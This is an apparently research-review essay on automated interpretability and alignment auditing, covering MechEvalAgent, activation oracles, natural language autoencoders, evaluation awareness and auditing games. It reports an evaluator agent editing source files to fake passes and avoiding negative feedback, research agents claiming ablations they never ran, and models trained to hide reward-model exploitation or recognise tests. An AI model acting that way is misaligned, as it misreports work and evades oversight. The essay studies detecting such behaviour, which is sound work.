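Bai, Holtzman and Tan describe agents that report ablations (experiments that remove a component to see what it does) although their code contains none. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Chenhao Tan (2025) describes a similar fault in a study of an indirect-object task. The agent's "validation" only checked whether each component in the proposed circuit was on the list of components the agent had to choose from, and never ran the model.

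Suppose the agent reported that ablating heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 confirmed the circuit. Its code would have to run the model normally, run it again with the three heads' outputs replaced, and compare how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" in each run. A reviewer should look for the second run and the line that replaces the outputs. If neither is there, the agent did not perform the ablation.

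A quicker test is to run the step on three random heads. If the step really ablates the heads, it will almost certainly give a different number. If it only checks that the heads are on the list, it will pass again, because the random heads are on the list too. Someone who reads only the report can't run either test.

Missing code is weaker evidence that an experiment wasn't run when people wrote the repository than when an agent was required to hand over all its code. MechEvalAgent found that a project on erasing concepts from models reported testing robustness to attacks but included no code for those tests. The researchers may have run them and not uploaded the scripts.

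### Agreement with human reviewers

Three of the paper's co-authors applied the same checklist by hand, with one reviewer per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 89 per cent of coherence items and 81 per cent of the items in each of the other two groups. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass. The averages in the paper imply that the reviewers failed about 42 of roughly 300 reproducibility items. An evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them

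$$1-\frac{42}{300}=86\%$$

of the time without finding a single fault. The share of known faults that MechEvalAgent found is more useful: it caught 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers identified, or 77 per cent.

Bai and colleagues also tested a version that could read only the report. It agreed with the reviewers nearly as often on coherence (85 per cent) but much less often on reproducibility (26 per cent) and generalisability (24 per cent). Part of that drop occurred because this version could not run anything and tended to mark items it could not check as failed.

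MechEvalAgent also raised 51 issues the reviewers had missed. Nobody outside the team confirmed these one by one. The same three co-authors rated its evaluations from 1 to 5 on whether they were correct, meaningful and complete, and the average was at least 4.7 for each group of items. They rated only one of the three runs, and the averages include items that passed, so they could be high even if some of the 51 issues were wrong.

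The number is also uncertain, because the paper's own breakdown implies 68 extra failures, 52 of them in reproducibility, perhaps because the two counts combine the three runs differently. Requiring an item to pass all three runs also produces false failures. If each run wrongly fails an item 5 per cent of the time, and the runs are independent, at least one of the three will wrongly fail it $1-0.95^3\approx14$ per cent of the time. Many of the disputed failures concern repeated blocks of code, which make code harder to read but don't make a finding false. MechEvalAgent found such blocks in 19 projects.

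Some of the extra issues are important and easy to verify. In a study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent's rerun gave 0.72. A single line of the agent's code shows that it used only the first 20 examples, which it didn't mention and the human reviewer didn't notice. In another study, MechEvalAgent pointed out that removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

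The reviewers caught 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, for example, the research agent presented an effect of +0.13 as if it covered the whole task, when it came from translation alone.

### Who checks the evaluator

Chenhao Tan argues that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their results. He expects automation to advance interpretability only if people automate some of the evaluation too. Goodfire also calls human verification the main obstacle to running more experiments. Bai and colleagues' reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, compared with about an hour or less for MechEvalAgent. (A later section covers the cost.)

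Goodfire considers a backlog of unreviewed experiments less harmful than one of unreviewed software, because researchers can work on related questions in the meantime. That depends on keeping unreviewed results out of later studies. Mechanist adds the findings it has validated to its database and uses them to form later hypotheses, so a false finding could cause errors in later studies.

An agent that reviews studies must itself be reviewed, and Chenhao Tan says his team does not yet know how to do this. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade this. It also altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and Bai and colleagues noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback. They report that stricter prompts nearly solved these problems. To prevent edits, they also restricted the agent's access to files and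 tracked changes with version control, neither of which depends on another model's judgement.

A reader can check a specific objection without trusting whoever raised it. When MechEvalAgent points to a line that selects 20 examples, a person can confirm the fault in a minute. But this works only for the faults it reports, because a pass gives the reader nothing comparable to check. Bai and colleagues accept that passing does not guarantee quality.

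Another reply is to add an evaluator built on a different model, as Goodfire did with GPT-5. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. MechEvalAgent uses Claude Code alone, and its replications use the same model as the original study. In the circuit experiments by Khan and colleagues, the stronger models were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them, so an evaluator built on such a model may also be weak at testing hypotheses, the step it has to check.

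A better way to measure missed faults would be to plant some. A researcher could take sound studies and delete an ablation from the code or limit a metric to 20 examples, leaving the reports unchanged. The share of planted faults that the evaluator finds is its detection rate, and the faults it reports in untouched copies give its false alarm rate. This doesn't require another evaluator to check the first, because the researcher already knows which faults were planted. The test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so people should still review a random sample of the studies that pass.

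### Good engineering and poor research

A study can run without errors and still be bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was how personas in language models are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect that data in a table has changed from what a model expects. Neither is a standard interpretability task, though the agent working on the second question searched the model's internals for a signal.

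Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and web access. The agents debugged their GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Humans helped only with logistics, such as a bug in the agent software. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours and argued in its paper that the model's internals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge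 leap" from a few failed attempts.

This is almost the opposite of the optimism Goodfire describes. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to make their results look better than they were, and the agents supplied a script that reproduced the results. A checker like MechEvalAgent might well have passed both papers on reproducibility.

AI reviewers noticed many of the problems the human experts raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so these reviews can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

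Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly the same faults, though the model found a better dataset. The team plans further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

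More time or money probably would not have helped the original runs, since both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. Someone running a similar study could require the agent to stop before abandoning its main hypothesis and show the test behind that decision. In these two runs, a researcher would then have seen the weak tests on the first day and could have intervened much earlier.

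## Training a model to describe activations in words

The methods described so far need new work for every neuron, circuit or question. Researchers can instead train an activation-reading model once, which takes another model's activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in words. Each new question then needs only another prompt. But the activation-reading model can write a fluent answer even when the activations don't contain that answer.

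An activation-reading model does not depend on the subject model's account of itself. Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term "agentic interpretability" for almost the opposite approach, in which a model helps its user understand it. This can work in an ordinary conversation, but a model trained to hide something could also hide it during that conversation.

### Putting activations into a prompt

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on LatentQA, the question-answering method from 2024 mentioned at the start. Their oracle is a copy of the subject model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the rest unchanged. A prompt to the oracle might read "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first two question marks is a placeholder for one activation. Early in the oracle's processing, the software adds activation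 $v_i$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ at that placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

The fraction keeps the activation's direction and sets its length to 1. Multiplying by $\|h_i\|$ then makes it as long as the hidden state it joins. The oracle can therefore accept activations from any layer, SAE directions, or the difference between two models' activations, with no further adjustment for scale. But normalizing discards the original length, so a tiny difference between two models gives the oracle the same input as a huge difference in the same direction.

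### What the oracle learns from

Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- The subject model has a system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the assistant behaves.
- The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, adapted from seven existing datasets.
- The oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and writes up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

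The last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples for it as they like. Roughly 600,000 of the examples came from this task. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

In all three tasks, the right answer comes from text that the researchers already have. But users want to ask questions that no text can answer, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. There is some reason to expect the skill to carry over to these questions. A model may store what it has inferred in much the same form as what it has read, and the oracle starts as a copy of the subject model, so it should already be able to process that form. However, an oracle can do well in training by recovering the text and answering from that, and training doesn't reward it for answering "I don't know".

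The secret-word test checks whether the oracle, which was trained only on the original Gemma-2-9B-IT, can also interpret activations from modified copies of it. Other researchers had trained 20 copies to play Taboo, each giving hints for one secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle for it. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, so it must have read something beyond the text. Most of its answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles answer even when confidence is low.

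A second test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies. The prompt contained only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to supply facts such as her favourite food. On the open models it was right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. It may have failed in some cases because the subject models did not firmly represent the facts. They could answer open questions about the biographies but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

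### Passing the answer through concepts

An oracle gives no indication of which part of an activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to fix this at Transluce by splitting the reader in two. An encoder compares each token's activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and discards all but the 16 strongest matches:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

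$W_{\text{enc}}$ measures the matches, $b$ is a bias, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the matches that are kept back into a vector. A decoder, a copy of the subject model with an adapter, receives only this vector and the question. Transluce's neuron-labelling pipeline labels each concept, so a user can look up which concepts the decoder received.

Huang and colleagues first trained both the encoder and the decoder on web text, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model being studied. The encoder reads Llama's activations on 16 tokens, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16. The researchers then trained the decoder alone to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's job.

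In one test, researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and included a "top-secret shortcut" that gave the answer. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama often claimed to have used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder, which describes Llama's activations in words, revealed the hint much more often. But those activations came from the user's message, which contained the hint, so the decoder may only have recovered the hint's wording. A better test would include prompts where Llama receives a hint and ignores it.

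Huang and colleagues also asked the decoder why Llama refuses harmful requests. Llama usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. They count this as corroboration because a separate process wrote the labels, but the evidence is weak because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events. They would need to show that the concept is less active when Llama answers harmless requests.

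The same problem affects their evidence on the 9.11 error. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90 per cent of the decimal comparisons, which fits Monitor's explanation that Llama treats the numbers as dates. If those concepts are just as active for 8.7 and 8.12, which Llama compares correctly, they don't explain the error.

Restricting the decoder to 16 concepts can also make it less successful. When Huang and colleagues disguised dangerous requests as part of a dream, the restricted decoder identified the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, and no other method reached 30 per cent. But on a different disguise, removing the restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out information it needed.

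### Explaining computations, and larger oracles

The training answers in these systems describe text or a user, never the model's computation. In November 2025, Transluce published *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, whose training targets include SAE features and the effects of activation patching. Researchers can check an answer about patching by running the experiment, so the model can't do well by only paraphrasing the input. Karvonen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does. This supports using a copy of the model being studied to build the model that describes its activations, though it doesn't show that the skill extends to questions that no experiment can settle.

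Transluce published *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* in August 2026. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recipe by Choi and colleagues, apparently from this work, that differs from the original in two ways. It feeds activations from every layer of the subject model into the matching layer of the oracle. Its training data also include the subject model's own replies and, for a small share, the next step in its reasoning. Questions about users and predictions of web text make up three-quarters of the training data.

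Other papers had proposed similar changes. *Reading between the layers* argues that a single layer leaves out information that a model spreads over several. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also recommends using several layers, along with text written by the subject model and a stronger injection. It describes these as partial fixes and predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task, which nobody has found yet.

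### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It has two modules, both made from copies of the subject model:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it.
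2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

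This objective doesn't require readable English, and in early runs the text sometimes turned to gibberish while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both modules on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the summaries, they instructed Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. When a finished NLA writes as though it were reporting thoughts, some of that style comes from these instructions.

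The method's main advantage is that a user doesn't need to know what to ask. An unprompted mention of a topic is also better evidence than an oracle's answer to a direct question about it, because the question gives the oracle something to guess from.

### Did Claude suspect a test?

Anthropic used an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and had another model grade the descriptions. If any description indicated awareness, they counted the whole transcript as showing it.

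By this measure, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a suspicion in its output. It mentioned one in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on only one evaluation, a scenario that gives it the chance to blackmail an engineer.

The counting rule makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated awareness, the share of transcripts wrongly counted would be

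$$1-0.999^{50}\approx 4.9\%.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated the error rate from real use. They found signs of awareness in 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations, and low rates in other user traffic. With so few transcripts, the coding result is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent is weak evidence by itself.

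The grader's definition is also broad enough to count descriptions such as "GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known science benchmark. Claude may represent the style of a question without representing that somebody is testing it. This matters most for the nine capability benchmarks, whose questions are widely available, and less for the blackmail scenario, where one description called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

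Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests never increased measured awareness on any of 11 evaluations, though several of the decreases were within noise. Steering Claude towards a "this is a test" direction increased measured awareness, and steering away reduced it. The steering result mostly shows that the NLA can detect a direction the researchers changed. Rewriting is a more realistic check, but it removes the format that might have misled the grader.

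Together, these checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, they don't justify reading 20 per cent as the probability that Claude suspected a test. The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate at which Claude stated its suspicion, because it samples only 50 tokens of a long response. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to where Claude stated it.

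### Fluent invention

The public oracles often produce answers too vague to check. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an independent critique from the MATS research programme, tested them with 77 questions about problems in mathematics, physics and logic. An LLM judge rated 49.4 per cent of the answers vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates, the oracle discussed the letters in "BANANA". Asked what answer the subject model was about to give to an arithmetic problem, it repeatedly said 10 or 12, whether the true answer was 138 or -8369.

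One way to avoid vague answers is to limit the possible answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an early Transluce oracle as a second opinion alongside a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), and compared the oracle's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" rather than reading its prose. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reversed the two options, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last. Limited answers are easier to score, but an oracle can also get them right by guessing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rephrasing a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by about 10 points.

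NLAs also invent details, and further training did not reduce the rate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest trusting broad themes more than names and quotations, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They also tried deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

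All three rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has shown that the same rules work for claims about a model's suspicion or intention, which can't be compared with any text.

### Answers from the text or from the reader

A correct answer may draw on nothing in the activations beyond the input text. Most of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby tokens, so it can reconstruct the text and then answer as any language model would, which researchers call text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the MATS critique, adds that an oracle can also answer from its own knowledge.

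The strictest control keeps the words the same and changes the model's internal state. The MATS team gave Qwen3 32B some problems with all the necessary information and others with a piece missing. They then found 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in both cases and didn't reveal whether anything was missing. The oracle gave the same classification in both cases for 53 of the 54 fragments. It never identified the missing information, and when nothing was missing, it reported that something was 59 per cent of the time.

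This is damaging, but it doesn't prove that the oracle ignored available information. The activations on such short fragments may not record whether the problem was complete. A probe trained on the same activations would help to settle this. The team did train one for another task, which was to detect when a user's stated preference had changed Qwen's answer:

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
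| Influence of the user's preference (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.77, probe on the same activations |
| Type of change in reasoning, four options | 66% | 47%, a model given only the tokens |
| Next tokens in the reasoning (F1) | 38% | 30%, a model given only the tokens |
| Previous tokens in the reasoning (F1) | 45% | 20%, a model given only the tokens |

The probe's score is inflated because the team tested it on the examples it was trained on. The four-option test had only 15 questions. The oracle's clearest advantage is in recovering previous tokens, a task that made up much of its training.

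The team asked Qwen about subjects that it censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong, and hoped that the oracle would reveal what Qwen left out of its answers. They also ran the oracle without activations to test whether it was relying on its own knowledge. It sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen and contains the same knowledge, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship.

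Models with a secret in their weights provide a cleaner test of whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) reads more than the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an NLA can outperform someone with the transcript only by using information that is in the activations but not in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged NLA verbalizers to Taboo models given the same text. Three models with different secret words produced three different answers, which can't be explained by the verbalizers reconstructing the text from the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and had an NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret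 word for most of the models.

These results show that NLAs can recover information that isn't in the text, at least when training has planted a single word that affects everything the model does. They are weaker evidence that NLAs can detect a passing suspicion in the middle of a long response. Training a reader on the suspect model's own activations can also introduce blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports them for particular concepts in oracles trained on fine-tuned models. If an unmodified original exists, researchers can avoid this risk by training the oracle on the original and applying it to the suspect copy, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

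None of these controls addresses the possibility that an oracle reports its own inference as the model's belief. In Anthropic's example, a model has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish, but an oracle could draw that conclusion itself. The same doubt applies to an encouraging result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), whose tests include identifying a writer's native language from an English essay. Qwen3-8B identified such traits more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings. The descriptions clearly contain more than a copy of the text, but the verbalizer may have inferred some of the additional information itself. A probe is less likely to make such inferences because it can only combine the activations' numbers in a simple way.

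### Good reconstruction, poor description

NLA training rewards reconstruction, which the two modules might achieve by developing a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The words can still identify an activation without explaining it, a criticism that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that a description was enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training loop works, and simple probes classified the same activations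 better. Picking one item from 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, which the topic and last few words of a passage could easily supply.

A description can also have a high FVE and still omit something important. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in its activations, leaving it out lowers FVE by only 0.01, so an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could leave it out every time. Better reconstruction also didn't reliably improve question-answering. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, the version from before reconstruction training sometimes did best.

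Causal tests give more direct evidence. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Opus 4.6 along the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model finished the poem with "mouse" or "house". But this steering might make those words more likely even if the model hadn't planned to write "rabbit".

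A second edit avoids that problem. Claude learned from the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a steering direction, and odd answers were more common with it than with a random direction. The result is more convincing because the edit never mentioned odd numbers. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not recur on Anthropic's public service. Repeating the test with claims known to be false would show how often an edit works when the original description was wrong.

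An NLA is most useful when another method can test what it suggests. In one transcript, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer. They also mentioned deception. An attribution graph supported the explanation that Claude relied on its earlier answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's result. The graph did not test whether Claude represented its answer as deceptive, so that part of the description remains unconfirmed.

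## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

Someone auditing a model for hidden behaviour doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well such audits work. One team trains a model with a concealed aim or quirk, and an auditor who hasn't been told what it is tries to find it. Because the team planted the behaviour, it can mark the auditor's answer right or wrong.

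### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters, have systematic biases. The test model tried to exploit these biases while hiding that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B in three steps:

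1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploit the biases, but left five biases out of this step.
3. They trained it not to reveal its aim under questioning.

After step 2, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often. A general aim of pleasing reward models explains this better than a list of separate habits.

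Three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark described below. Marks and colleagues also found that the model sometimes revealed something about the biases when it wasn't writing as the assistant. This happened in 1.2 per cent of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. Ten of these continuations would give an auditor about a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one clue. Neither approach worked on the rebuilt model, so a technique's success can depend on details of how the test model was made.

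People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill, so four teams are too few to tell which tools affected the results.

### Three auditing agents

In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human auditors with agents, which can start the same game afresh any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three:

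- The investigator looks for the cause of a model's misbehaviour, using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools, including SAE features.
- The evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't.
- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to find unspecified bad behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts it selected.

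Only the investigator agent played the game from Marks and colleagues. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, it had tools similar to those of the human teams. Single investigations succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. The success rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

Pooling helps because investigators tend to fixate on an early hypothesis. Two runs that start identically can notice different oddities in their first conversations and then follow different leads, so several runs together cover more possibilities than one long run. Boyer (2025), whose reading-group notes share the title *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that the pooling agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each report is right with probability $p$, the chance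 that at least one of the ten is right is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

This is 75 per cent for $p=0.13$, and 65 per cent for $p=0.10$, the lower end of VentureBeat's range. The pooled result of 42 per cent is well below both, assuming the reports came from similar runs. So the pooling agent probably often had a correct report and didn't choose it. More investigations alone won't fix that, because they add wrong reports as well as correct ones.

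Anthropic found that interpretability and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were key to winning the game. In one example, the investigator used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Boyer concludes that an investigator needed at least one of the two kinds of tool, but adds that it did far worse when the interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of training. Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

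### An investigation that found the source

Anthropic published the record of an agent's investigation that ran for about 780 turns. The agent could chat with the model, write the start of the model's replies, search the training data and keep notes. It had no tool for reading SAE features.

By turn 30 the agent had blamed the model's habits on a commercial bias from reward-model training. At turn 126 it searched the training data for patterns it had seen in conversation with the model. It found more than 175 matches and came across an invented study cited as "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024". By turn 132 it had used these results to trace the habits correctly to documents about fictional research.

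The agent's explanation then got worse. At turn 738 it found the same habits in answers about beekeeping and sewing, which it thought no study of reward models could have covered. In its final report, the agent attributed the behaviour, with "95% confidence", to coordinated fabrications across almost all of human knowledge. The planted aim, which the report never states, explains the beekeeping answers more simply, since a model trying to please reward models would do so on any subject.

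The report also lists 139 behaviours, several of them about film recommendations, although the planted documents describe only 52 biases. Another entry is that the model "penalizes calling animals 'cute'", which makes sense for a reward model but not for a chatbot, so the agent probably copied it from the documents without testing it. Finding the documents was enough to solve the game, but an engineer acting on this report would still need to work out what the model was trying to do and which behaviours were real.

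### AuditBench

A single test model can't show whether a tool works in general. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that reviews research papers, makes this point about the early auditing games, where a tool might have worked only because of how one model was built.

AuditBench addresses this with 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some show up in many conversations, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment. Others need a particular setting, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

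- **Conversations.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour.

The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The team therefore trained two versions of each model not to admit it, one more strongly than the other. This gives $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

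The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses. An LLM judge counts the investigation as a success if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and chat with each of 12 tools. They ran 16 investigations per model in each of these 13 setups, or 11,648 in all.

Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the model. Prefilling writes the start of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue plain text. Each also has a version in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs per call. Another tool supplies summaries of conversations held by Petri, a separate auditing agent. The remaining five use the model's internals: two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens and an activation oracle.

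| Added to chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the audited model's internals. They succeed mainly because of the helper model, since the same sampling methods add nothing without it. The comparison lacks a control in which a helper model writes 100 varied questions for ordinary chat, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from unusual sampling and how much from trying many more inputs.

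The overall scores hide large differences between the ways the models were trained:

| Planted through | Training against confession | Average change from the five tools that use internals | Text completion with a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | -3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point | Modest gain |
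| Conversations | Stronger | -3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Text completion works well on the models trained on documents because those models have learned to produce text about their own behaviour. On the models that were hardest to audit, which were trained on conversations and trained more strongly not to confess, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

### Useful evidence that doesn't help the agent

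Before running full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues tested what each tool reveals by itself. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs at once and guessed the behaviour. In the other, a judge was told the behaviour and decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on such tests did not improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

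One reason is that the agent doesn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have used text completion, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often began the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found the model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those.

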